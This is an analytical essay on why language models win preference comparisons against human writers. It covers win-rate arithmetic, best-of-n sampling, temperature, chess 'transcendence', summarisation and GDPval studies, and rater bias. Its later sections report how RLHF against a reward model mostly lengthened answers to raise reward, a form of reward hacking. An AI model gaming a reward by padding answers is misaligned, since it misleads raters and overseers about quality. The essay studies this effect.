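Suppose a thousand writers answer the same prompt and someone ranks their answers on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An answer at 0.7 is better than 70% of the human answers, so it wins 70% of its comparisons with randomly chosen human answers. A model's win rate is therefore the average position of its answers in the human ranking. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this rule in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* for a model competing with an altered version of itself,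 and the arithmetic is the same when the model competes with people.

If the model imitates the writers perfectly, its answers spread evenly over the whole ranking. Their average position is 0.5, so raters prefer the model's answer to a writer's 50% of the time.

Now suppose that the model imitates people perfectly except that it never produces an answer from the worst fraction $f$ of the ranking. Its answers spread evenly from $f$ to 1, so the win rate is

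$$\frac{1+f}{2}$$

If a model's answers matched the human ones with the worst 12% removed, they would beat a randomly chosen human answer 56% of the time. Removing the worst 20% would raise the win rate to 60%. If RLHF removes the worst of human writing, as Touvron and colleagues argued for Llama 2, it could produce win rates like these even if no model answer were better than the best human answers.

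The model could even lose some of its best answers and still win most comparisons. If its answers were spread evenly from the 20th to the 92nd percentile of human answers, their average would be the 56th percentile, so the model would win 56% of the time without ever reaching the top 8% of human answers.

### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-n sampling can raise the win rate much further, at least in theory. Take a model that imitates people perfectly, draw $n$ answers, and let a perfect judge keep the best one. Together with the human answer, that makes $n+1$ answers of the same average quality, and each is equally likely to be the best of them all. The human answer comes out on top once in $n+1$ times, so the model's win rate is

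$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

This gives 80% for four answers and 98.5% for 64.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this figure is an upper bound, because ties lower it. In one of their examples, a model gives one good answer half the time and one bad answer the other half. Even with unlimited draws, the selected answer's win rate is only 75%, because the opponent also gives the good answer half the time and each tie counts as half a win. Questions with one short correct answer are similar.

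Measured gains are far smaller than the formula implies. WebGPT's best-of-64 answers beat single answers from the same model 68% of the time. A perfect judge choosing the best of 64 would have reached 98.5%, and would need only two answers to choose from to reach 67%.

Part of the shortfall comes from the raters who do the measuring. If a rater picks the better answer with probability $r$, a true win rate of $p$ becomes

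$$rp + (1-r)(1-p)$$

At $r = 0.75$, a true 60% is measured as 55%. Random mistakes pull the result towards 50%, but they can't push it past 50% as long as raters are right more often than wrong, so they can't explain why a model beats its writers. This formula doesn't cover tastes that raters share, such as a liking for long answers, because those aren't random.

Two of WebGPT's raters agreed 73% of the time, which lets us estimate $r$. If both are right with the same probability and make mistakes independently, they agree with probability $r^2 + (1-r)^2$, so $r$ is about 0.84. A true win rate of 98.5% would then appear as about 83%, so noisy raters could account for roughly half of the gap between 98.5% and 68%. The real share is probably smaller, because raters make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better. The same correction would raise WebGPT's 56% win rate against its writers to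 about 59%.

Much of the rest probably comes from the reward model's errors. Touvron and colleagues' helpfulness reward model predicted the annotators' choice only 63.2% of the time overall, and did little better than chance on close pairs. Drawing more answers produces more close pairs among the best ones. With 64 candidates, several are likely to be nearly as good as the best, so the reward model has to choose where it is least reliable. Its accuracy also improves slowly with more data. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by only about 1.8%.

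Imperfect imitation lowers the win rate against people even more directly. Suppose 26% of a model's answers are worse than anything a writer would submit, and the rest are perfect imitations. The model then wins 37% of the time, which matches the earlier estimate for WebGPT's single answers. If it draws four answers and a judge discards the bad ones, the win rate rises to almost 50%, because the chance that all four are bad is below half a percent. This selection only removes faults the model introduced. To get past 50%, the judge has to choose well among the sound answers, which is harder than spotting a bad one.

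### Low temperature as a vote among writers

Lowering the temperature can also remove errors, without needing a judge. Suppose ten writers answer a factual question. Four give the right answer and the other six each make a different mistake. A model that learns from all ten gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each mistake 10%. At a temperature of 1, it is right 40% of the time, like the average writer. At a lower temperature, it chooses the most likely answer more often, so it is right more often.

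At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability before rescaling. The right answer then has a weight of 0.16 and the six mistakes have 0.01 each, so the model is right 73% of the time. At a temperature of 0, it is always right, even though most of the writers were wrong. This is like a vote that the right answer wins if it gets more votes than any single mistake.

If all six writers had made the same mistake, that mistake would be the most common answer. The model would then be right 31% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and never at 0. Low temperature favours whichever answer is most common, so it removes errors only when they differ from one another.

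Rare errors add up over a long answer. If writers get one word in 500 wrong at random, about 21% of their 120-word answers contain an error. A model that has learned this error rate exactly, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, would make an error in about one answer in 2,000. If any error puts an answer below all the error-free ones, the model has in effect removed the worst 21% of human answers, and by the earlier formula it wins about 61% of the time.

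Real prose is less tidy than the ten-writer example. Two good answers can begin with different words, so a vote on the next word may choose between styles rather than between right and wrong. The best temperature in practice also isn't always low. Nakano and colleagues chose 0.8 after tests with raters, which would raise the model's accuracy in the ten-writer example only from 40% to 49%. Their selection among 64 answers also depended on variety, which a lower temperature would have reduced.

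### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this idea on chess, where skill can be measured objectively. They trained three small language models to continue, character by character, the records of games that people had played on Lichess, a website that rates its players. The first model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, the second from players rated up to 1300 and the third from players rated up to 1500. The models never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

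Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. At a temperature of 0.001, where the model almost always picks the most probable character, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Zhang and colleagues also give a figure of about 1450 for the 1000 model. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% of the points against one rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, the models did not surpass the players they had learned from.

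The improvement came largely from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the 1000 model's chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, as one would expect if the lower temperature mainly prevented blunders. The model outperformed the players it learned from even though it still chose Stockfish's top move only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

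Zhang and colleagues also prove when a model can beat its best teacher, assuming that it has unlimited data and reproduces the mixture of its teachers exactly. At a temperature of 1, the quality of its answers is the average of its teachers' quality, which can't exceed the best teacher's. At a low enough temperature, the model beats the best teacher if and only if its most probable answers do. This can happen with several specialists who are each reliable in their own area and guess at random elsewhere, or with a single teacher who knows the right answer but sometimes makes random mistakes.

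*Beyond the Teacher* (2026) reports a related effect when a student AI model learns from one teacher model, using simulated household tasks such as heating an apple. At their peak, two students solved 57.4% of the tasks their teachers usually failed and more than 93% of those their teachers usually solved, but the lead was temporary. These students also made their own attempts during training, so they did more than copy finished work.

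The chess model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data was too uniform. In common positions, they found that players chose from a narrower range of moves as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, and the measure of variety leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

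Chat training has a similar gap. Developers usually buy one demonstration per prompt, so the model has no set of answers from several writers to the same question from which to take a majority vote. It has to combine what different people wrote for similar prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also improved several language models' scores on a reading test, but they did not compare those models with the people who wrote their training text.

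### When writers make the same mistakes

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group, shows how much the vote can improve accuracy when errors are independent. The study used fictional facts and 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of the facts and made random mistakes on the rest. A model trained on the experts' statements answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

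Real people's mistakes overlap much more than independent mistakes would. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) studied people who labelled images, judged emotions in video clips or forecast world events. Three people were all wrong about the same image 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. For the clips and the forecasts, the figure was 2.7. If each person is wrong 10% of the time, three people with independent errors are all wrong once in 1,000 cases, but at 39 times that rate they are all wrong about once in 26.

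In the forecasting data, forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training, but teammates who could see one another's forecasts were wrong together more often. If this carries over to writing, giving writers the same instructions may do little harm, but writers who all consult the same web page may repeat its mistakes. A model trained on their answers would then repeat those mistakes more consistently than the writers did.

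Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared scattered and shared errors by training models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would put 50% of the probability on the correct solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59% on it, though smaller models showed no such preference. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the figure stayed just below 50% at every size. A different false rule gave the correct solution a small advantage, so consistency alone doesn't explain the results.

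Krestnikov's 59% goes beyond what Zhang and colleagues assumed, since their ideal model only reproduces the mixture it learned from. Training may therefore filter out some scattered errors before anyone lowers the sampling temperature. Errors that many texts share are more likely to survive, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models reproduce factual errors from their training data.

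A model can still overcome common misconceptions if the people who hold them write about the subject less often than those who know better. Abreu and colleagues tested this with simulated experts who each knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about their own areas. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Having contractors write their own prompts, as many did for InstructGPT, could have a similar effect, because people tend to ask about things they know. No developer seems to have tested whether this helped.

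### Beating the average writer and beating the best

The human ranking can also be used to calculate how often a model would beat stronger human answers. The table gives the model's win rates if five writers answer each prompt and it has to beat the best of their answers, as chosen by a perfect judge. These rates follow from the formulas and assume no ties and no mistakes by the raters.

| The model's answers | Against one human answer | Against the best of five |
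|---|---:|---:|
| Perfect imitation | 50% | 17% |
| Worst 12% removed | 56% | 19% |
| Worst 20% removed | 60% | 21% |
| Always at position 0.6 | 60% | 8% |
| Best of 4, perfect judge | 80% | 44% |
| Best of 64, perfect judge | 98.5% | 93% |

A model with a 56% win rate against ordinary human answers might win only 19% of the time against the best of five human answers. Two models with the same 60% win rate against ordinary answers can also differ greatly against the best of five. A model whose answers are always better than 60% of human answers rarely beats the best of five, while one that merely avoids the worst human answers sometimes does.

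Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" only for a model that beats its best teacher, as two of their three chess models did. The OpenAI and Anthropic experiments used a weaker standard. They compared the model with whichever hired writer had answered the prompt, so their win rates are averages over the writers. Neither company reported how the model did against the strongest writer, who could have beaten it comfortably even though the group lost 56% of the time.

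A model could beat even the best writer without writing anything beyond human ability, because the best writer makes mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues say that their results give no evidence of solutions a human expert couldn't devise. Touvron and colleagues suggest that a model can write what even the best annotators would not. Showing this would take different evidence, such as raters preferring the model's answers to the best text skilled writers can produce with time to revise.

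## Whether the human writers were weak, tested with better writers

If models won because the human writers were weak, better writers should lose less often. OpenAI and Anthropic each compared their model with a single pool of hired writers, so their results can't show how much the writers' skill mattered. Studies of summaries are more informative because raters have compared models with human summaries of very different quality, from fragments of text from news websites to careful work by people who had up to two hours. OpenAI has also compared models with experienced professionals on tasks from their own jobs.

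### Reference texts that nobody wrote as summaries

Researchers who build summarising systems need many thousands of human-written examples, and the cheapest method is to collect text that already exists. CNN/DailyMail, one of the most widely used collections, pairs news articles with the bullet-point highlights that the two websites publish alongside them. The highlights serve as the reference texts that a model learns to imitate.

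Stiennon and colleagues had raters score these highlights and also the first three sentences of each article, a summary that requires no writing. On a seven-point scale, the first three sentences averaged 6.23 and the highlights averaged 5.54. The first three sentences were about 50% longer, which helped them cover more of the story, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after a statistical adjustment to equal length. The highlights scored lower even though raters had instructions to care less about smooth prose, so that they wouldn't mark the highlights down for being bullet points.

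The researchers then checked whether the raters were mistaken. In 20 of 143 comparisons, the rater had preferred the three sentences to the highlights by at least three points. Thirteen of those 20 highlights left out a key point of the article, and ten included information that the article didn't contain, so the raters' complaints were reasonable. Journalists often write highlights for readers who have already seen the headline, but the dataset leaves the headline out.

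Those 20 cases were only 14% of the total, but without them the highlights would have gained about half a point, which is most of the gap. Excluding them favors the highlights a little, because it removes their worst losses and keeps their biggest wins. Still, the result fits the earlier calculation, in which a model wins most comparisons just by avoiding texts as bad as the worst human ones.

A model can also beat such texts after learning from them. T5, a Google model trained to imitate the highlights, scored 5.92 with summaries of almost exactly the same length. About 69% of its word pairs came from the article, against 37% for the highlights, and a model that copies more has fewer chances to make things up. But OpenAI's own model trained to imitate the highlights scored 5.4, slightly below them.

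*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the one that studied chess) examined the highlights and also XSUM, a collection of BBC articles. XSUM's makers used the bold opening of each article as its summary and removed it from the article, so any fact that appeared only in the opening has no support in the remaining text.

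Raters on Mechanical Turk gave the XSUM references 0.37 for faithfulness, where 1 would mean they found every summary true to its article. They gave 0.97 to Instruct Davinci, OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, which hadn't trained specifically on those references. Two older systems that had learned from the references scored 0.57 and 0.58, so they were more faithful than the texts they had imitated.

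Bad references could also make Instruct Davinci's summaries less faithful. When Zhang and colleagues put five XSUM references into its prompt as examples, its faithfulness dropped from 0.97 to 0.77, while its coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83 out of five. The model apparently imitated the references' neat style and, like them, added unsupported facts. On CNN/DailyMail, where raters had scored the references much higher for faithfulness, at 0.84, the examples barely changed the model's faithfulness score.

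### Six freelance writers against a model

The references' low scores are weak evidence of how well a person can summarise when asked and paid to. Zhang and colleagues therefore hired six freelance writers on Upwork, all with experience of writing such as blog posts and product descriptions. They chose them after a trial in which candidates summarised five articles.

The writers summarized 100 articles, half from each collection, with three writers per article. Each summary had to be about 50 words long, written as if for a newsletter that keeps its readers up to date. A summary took 12 to 15 minutes and paid \$4, or \$16 to \$20 an hour. The writers were competent and decently paid, but they weren't news editors and had little time for each summary.

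One of the articles was about a pink Hermès handbag priced at £140,000. The CNN/DailyMail reference calls it a "rare tote" and mentions Hermès only in its last sentence, as a brand that Kim Kardashian and Victoria Beckham like. The freelancer opened with the brand, gave the price and reported that experts consider the bag a good investment. Instruct Davinci covered the price, the rubies on the bag and its value as an investment. A reader who missed the headline could follow the freelancer's or Instruct Davinci's summary, but would struggle with the reference.

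As a quality check, raters on Mechanical Turk scored 100 of the freelancers' summaries on the same scales as before. The other two rows average the results from the two collections.

| Summaries | Faithfulness (0–1) | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference texts | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

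Replacing the references with work by paid freelancers closed about 85% of the gap to the model in both faithfulness and relevance. In coherence, the freelancers scored higher than the model. So most of the model's apparent superiority over people on this task came from using scraps of website text to represent human writing.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a direct comparison. Six raters each saw the same 100 pairs, without knowing which summary was the model's, and could call a pair equal. The researchers also kept the lengths close, at 53 words on average for the freelancers and 52 for the model. (Instruct Davinci kept overshooting its limit, so they had to ask for 25 words to get 50.)

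Overall, the raters liked the two sources equally, but they hardly agreed about individual pairs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed more, at 0.32, about which summary contained more facts, and that result was also nearly even, with 51.1% for the freelancers.

The tie reflected differences in taste more than equal quality. Each rater had a fairly stable preference, some for the model and some for the freelancers, and one who had also worked as a writer on the project preferred the opposite of their own style. If three raters choose the model 60% of the time and three choose it 40% of the time, the total is even although no rater is indifferent. With only six raters, a different six could easily have produced an overall preference for either side.

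The styles did differ clearly. Instruct Davinci copied long stretches of the article, about 12 words at a time by one measure, compared with two for the freelancers. The freelancers never copied a whole sentence in the sample that the researchers checked by hand.

### Scraped references again

Later in 2023, Pu, Gao and Wan reported in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* that raters preferred summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to human ones on all five tasks. They concluded that most conventional research on summarising was no longer necessary. Their result doesn't reverse the tie with the freelancers, because Pu and colleagues didn't hire writers. They built new datasets by the old methods, for example by taking new articles and highlights from the Daily Mail's website. This ensured that the models hadn't seen the texts in training, but it didn't improve the references.

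The "human" summaries were only partly human in one task, summarising English articles in Chinese. The researchers ran the English references through Google Translate, and a graduate student corrected the output. The study was also small, with 50 documents per task and two graduate students judging each task.

Pu and colleagues also counted the sentences that contained errors or unsupported claims. The human texts had 151 across the five tasks, and GPT-4's had 43. But 108 of the 151 came from two tasks, summarizing several news articles at once and summarizing computer code. On the Chinese task, the human texts had 15 and GPT-4's had 16.

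Most of the human "hallucinations" in those two tasks added information that wasn't in the source rather than contradicting it. A writer who knows the subject may add something true, and a method that checks only the source will count it as a hallucination. The tests therefore show that the references were poor summaries of the documents the raters saw, but not that they were false.

*Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (Fonseca and Cohen, 2024) found a similar result for scientific papers. Evaluators chose the best of three summaries, one from a peer review and two from models. The models' summaries received 83% of the votes, but they would have received 67% by chance because they were two of the three candidates. The study used only 30 papers, and Fonseca and Cohen wrote that they weren't trying to show that the models' summaries are superior.

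### Better references and the models of 2026

Human writers did much better in a study with stronger human texts and longer documents. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested five leading models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models summarized long Chinese web novels, scientific papers, sets of news articles, recorded academic talks and EU laws in 24 languages. The human summaries included editors' synopses of the novels, news reports about the papers and the EU's official summaries of its laws. Many were written for readers who relied on them.

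Raters saw the source with six unlabelled summaries, one by a human and five by models, and ranked the summaries. They placed the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. The human summaries were the most informative and faithful, but those from GPT-5.4 and Claude were more coherent.

Liu and colleagues also had the five models judge the summaries, excluding each model's judgments of its own. The models chose the human summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons, even more often than the raters did.

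These raters agreed with one another far more than those in the freelancer study, with an alpha of at least 0.70 on every quality, partly because Liu and colleagues selected them for agreement. They admitted only the 167 of 787 candidates whose scores on trial summaries tracked those of five specialists, and later removed anyone whose scores drifted too far from the other raters'. The win rates therefore reflect the preferences of careful readers who share one idea of a good summary, and other readers might be less impressed by the human texts.

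The length of the source also seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues sorted the scientific papers by length, the human lead in informativeness grew from 0.18 points on a five-point scale for the shortest third to 0.54 for the longest. This could explain some of the contrast with the freelancer study, because a short news story gives a skilled writer few chances to choose better material than a model does.

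The study also supports the suspicion about "hallucinations" in human texts. When Liu and colleagues checked claims only against the source, the human texts about scientific papers scored worse than the models'. When they also allowed evidence from the web, the human texts no longer scored worse, because the writers had added background that was true but absent from the papers.

### Making sure that people did the writing

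Human text can also mislead because a model wrote it. A writer in a hurry may paste in a chatbot's answer, and a comparison between people and a model then partly sets the model against itself. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the "human" texts comes from the model under test, and the model beats genuine human texts with a win rate of $w$. The measured win rate is then

$$(1-c)\,w + \frac{c}{2}$$

If 40% of the writers' texts actually came from the model, a true win rate of 70% would fall to 62%, and a true win rate of 30% would rise to 38%. This kind of cheating pulls results towards a tie, so it shrinks the lead of whichever side is stronger. It could create a false lead for the model only if writers had used a weaker model than the one under test.

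OpenAI and Anthropic published their comparisons with hired writers before ChatGPT existed, so writers submitting chatbot answers as their own probably does not explain the results. The problem is more serious for anyone who has bought demonstrations since. A developer who pays for human answers but receives a chatbot's trains the new model to imitate an old one, including its errors. A finding that the new model is "as good as the human writers" would then show only that it matches the old model.

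To address this, Liu and colleagues commissioned new summaries under stricter conditions. They recruited 81 people online, gave them the same instructions the models received and allowed up to two hours for each document. The writers could consult books, papers and Wikipedia but not AI tools. Liu and colleagues don't describe any check on whether the writers followed these rules.

The new summaries did slightly better than the original references. Averaged over the five collections, they raised the human lead over the models from 0.38 to 0.44 points in informativeness and from 0.34 to 0.39 in faithfulness. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models had been trained on the original references, which had made the human lead look smaller than it was.

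That interpretation doesn't follow, because both tests used the same documents, and a model that had benefited from seeing the old references would have benefited in both. Only the human text changed. A simpler explanation is that the new writers did better because they had plenty of time and the same instructions as the models, whereas the original writers had been writing for other purposes. The improvement is small and rests on 24 documents from each collection, but its direction fits the weak-writer explanation.

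### A day's work by professionals

A 50-word summary is a modest test of human skill. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI recruited people from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, journalism and engineering. They had an average of 14 years' experience in their occupations and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each contributed tasks based on their actual work, along with the finished product, such as a legal memo, a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a technical drawing.

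Human graders judged the models on 220 of the full collection's 1,320 tasks. The professionals reported spending an average of 404 minutes on each of the 220, though another table in the same paper gives a mean of nine and a half hours and a median of five. Even the lower mean is about 27 times what a WebGPT writer spent on an answer. At median wages for the occupations, a task cost \$361, about 90 times what Zhang and colleagues paid for a news summary.

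Other experts from the same occupation graded the work without being told who or what had produced it. They typically spent more than an hour on a comparison, and two graders agreed 71% of the time. The blinding wasn't perfect, because Patwardhan and colleagues didn't change the models' style. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

In this first round, the professionals stayed ahead. Graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. This figure counts a tie as a full success, so 50% wouldn't mean parity. The usual win rate counts a tie as half a success, and would have been about 43% if a tenth of the comparisons had been ties.

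Claude, Gemini and Grok lost mostly because they didn't fully follow the instructions, and some models failed to supply a promised file. GPT-5 lost mainly because of bad formatting, such as black squares in more than half of its PDFs. Telling it to check its own work and picking the best of four attempts together raised its win rate by about five percentage points. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker, and in 23% of ratings they thought it should have won.

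The professionals' lead lasted a few months. By December 2025, *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discussed a model's 70.9% win rate against them. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Professionals therefore won 15.1% of the comparisons with GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 won more often than they did unless about 70% of the comparisons were ties.

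Weak writers can't explain that rise if OpenAI kept the same tasks and the same human work, because then only the models changed between autumn 2025 and April 2026. Part of the gain may have come from practice, since OpenAI had published the instructions and files for all 220 tasks. But the models had started just short of parity and had obvious faults to fix, so a large real improvement is easy to believe.

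GDPval also leaves out much of what professionals do. Each task comes with full instructions and allows no questions or later changes, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to less than half their length. The comparison therefore covers producing a document from set instructions, which is also what a writer of demonstrations does.

By late 2026, prominent tests were comparing models with one another rather than with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks models on GDPval tasks using a chess-style rating. Its top three models, from Anthropic, Meta and Kimi, are nearly tied, within ten points of each other, but the ratings don't measure how far ahead of a professional they are. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports no GDPval score. It gives scores on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to medical questions,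 where GPT-6 Astra got 63.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 60.5%, but it lists no doctors' score beside them.

### How much better writers could change

WebGPT and Anthropic's model could have reached their 56% win rates by winning half their comparisons with the best 88% of the hired writers' answers and all their comparisons with the worst 12%. An editor who reliably rejected the worst answer in every eight would then have produced a tie. Careless work by a minority of writers could therefore account for these early models' whole lead.

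But a few careless writers can't account for GPT-5.5's lead over professionals. If a tenth of its comparisons were ties, its win rate would be about 80%, counting each tie as half a win. By the same reasoning, the professionals would have to discard the worst 60% of their work to match the model. They had also passed a stricter selection than any group of demonstration writers described so far.

But newer models don't beat good writers at everything. GPT-5.4 was in both 2026 comparisons. It matched or beat professionals with long experience in 83% of GDPval comparisons, but lost at least 66% of its comparisons with human summaries. If the humans' skill determined these results, the professionals should have done at least as well as the people who wrote the summaries.

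The two tests differed in other ways that could matter more than who the writers were. OpenAI's models could search the web and run code during the GDPval tasks, while the summarising models had a single attempt and a length limit. Liu and colleagues found that telling the summarising models to list the main claims before writing helped them a little, lowering the human win rate on informativeness from 71% to 66%. The raters also had different tasks, since those judging summaries had to score informativeness and faithfulness separately before ranking the texts. A summary can also fail by leaving out something important on page 90, which a model might be more likely to miss than a patient reader.

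All of these tests used better writers to compete with the model, not to write its training demonstrations. They therefore leave open whether a model trained on excellent demonstrations would write better than one trained on ordinary ones. Stiennon and colleagues considered a related test, spending as much of their workers' time on high-quality demonstrations as on comparisons, but decided that it was too expensive. Zhang and colleagues couldn't rule out that older summarising systems would have done much better with good training texts. At GDPval's \$361 a task, the roughly 13,000 demonstrations used for InstructGPT would cost about \$4.7 million, less than the \$8 million that Meta reportedly spent on comparisons for Llama 2.

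## How length, style and familiarity sway raters

Raters can prefer a model's answer to a good writer's if they reward things that don't make an answer better, such as extra words or a confident tone. This was a concern in Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit experiment, because the model summaries that beat the human ones were also longer.

### Reddit summaries at equal length

Reddit users often finish a long post with "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) and a sentence or two of summary. Stiennon and colleagues filtered a collection of about three million such posts down to 123,169. They kept only posts whose summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length. They trained models to imitate these summaries, trained some of the models further with RLHF, and asked raters to compare the models' summaries with the posters' own.

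Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters, the figure was 43%, so imitation alone wasn't enough to match the posters, as was probably also the case for WebGPT. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did best, at about 70%. Raters gave its summaries full marks 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' summaries.

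In one post, a 20-year-old man asked for advice about a first date at the beach. His own summary has 21 words and the 6.7B model's has 28. The model's summary mentions that the date is tomorrow and that the pair will cycle there, both of which his leaves out. It also ends with "Thanks!", which adds no information.

To estimate what raters would have chosen at equal length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices. It amounts to the Bradley–Terry formula with an extra term for length:

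$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(s_A - s_B + b \ln \frac{L_A}{L_B}\right)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are scores for the two systems that wrote the summaries, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the summaries' lengths, and $b$ measures how strongly the raters' choices follow length. When the summaries are equally long, the logarithm of the length ratio is 0, so the last term vanishes. The length-controlled win rate is calculated from the remaining terms.

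Suppose the 6.7B model's summaries were typically a third longer than the posters', as in the beach example. The logarithm of the length ratio is then about 0.29. With $b$ at 0.8 and a score lead of 0.62, the total is 0.85 and the win rate is 70%. Without the length term, the total is 0.62 and the win rate is 65%. The typical length and the value of $b$ are made up, but the two win rates match the reported drop of about five points, to around 65%.

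The same drop would take the 1.3B model from 61% to about 56%, so length would account for nearly half of its lead over the posters, compared with a quarter of the larger model's lead.

### What length control can't settle

The regression removes the effect of everything that varies with length, including real content. For example, mentioning the cycling makes a summary longer. If raters preferred the summary for that detail, controlling for length removes part of a genuine advantage, but the correction is right if they preferred it because it looked more thorough. Their choices alone don't show which reason they had.

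The instructions make this harder to judge. Stiennon and colleagues told raters that a good summary is short and to the point, but listed brevity below clarity, accuracy, purpose and capturing the essence of the post. A rater who followed the instructions would often have picked the fuller summary.

People also edited summaries to improve them, and other raters compared the old and new versions. Raters preferred the improved version 89% of the time when the edit had made it longer, and still preferred it 76% of the time when the edit had made it shorter. The difference could be due to a bias towards length, or it could just be harder to improve a summary by cutting it.

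Another weakness is that the regression uses one value of $b$ for every system, although extra words may raise ratings more in some summaries than in others. On news articles, an extra 100 characters was associated with a rating increase of 0.87 points on a seven-point scale for the 6.7B RLHF model, but only 0.14 for the human-written highlights. The highlights were already much longer, so diminishing returns may explain most of the difference.

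These raters don't seem to have cared most about length. When both summaries came from the 6.7B RLHF model, raters chose the longer one only 56% of the time. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed the Reddit comparisons for 13 features, using GPT-4o to assess some of them. Each feature's score was the share of pairs in which the preferred summary had more of it, minus the share in which it had less. The highest scores, both about 0.6, were for matching the post's intent and matching its level of formality. If there were no ties, a score of 0.6 would mean that the preferred summary did better on that feature in about four pairs out of five.

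Language models put far more weight on length. When Oh and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write summaries that deserved ratings from 1 to 5, the score for length was 0.978, so the summaries meant to rate higher were almost always longer.

### How training magnifies a mild taste for length

A small preference among raters can become a large one in a reward model trained on their choices. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied this in WebGPT's comparisons. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the raters' choices 55.7% of the time, barely more than chance. But among answers to the same question, the scores of a reward model trained on those comparisons had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

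RLHF with that reward model lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. Singhal and colleagues then sorted the answers into bins of similar length. Only 2% of the rise in reward came from better scores within the bins, and the rest came from the move to longer answers. Better scores within the bins accounted for 53% of the rise on technical questions from Stack Exchange and 27% on a set of dialogues.

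They also trained models without a reward model, scoring answers only by how close they came to a target length. On the WebGPT questions, the resulting model beat the SFT model it started from 56% of the time, almost as often as ordinary RLHF did (58%). On the dialogues, it did slightly better than ordinary RLHF, at 64% against 63%.

The length-trained model must have improved in some way besides length, so its results don't prove that RLHF only teaches models to write more. When Singhal and colleagues kept the longest of eight answers from the SFT model, these averaged 141 tokens, more than the length-trained model's 118, but won only 48% of the time on the WebGPT questions. They suspect the improvement came from the penalty for departing from the SFT model, which may have discouraged repetition and pushed the model towards fuller description. Without the penalty, the length-trained model's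 win rate fell to 53%.

Language models stood in for human judges in all these tests, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may also favour length. On the Stack Exchange questions, the researchers also tried balancing the comparisons so that longer answers no longer won more often, then training a new reward model on them. The language model trained with it wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and the judges preferred its answers to those of the ordinary RLHF model 57% of the time.

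Reward models can also learn odder biases. Stiennon and colleagues took human-written summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their 1.3B reward model scored the version with the added question higher about two thirds of the time, while the 6.7B model mostly scored the original higher.

### Length control for an AI judge

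The best-known length correction applies to AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that length could easily sway the result. They asked the baseline model to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare these answers with the same model's ordinary ones. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time and the detailed ones 64.3%.

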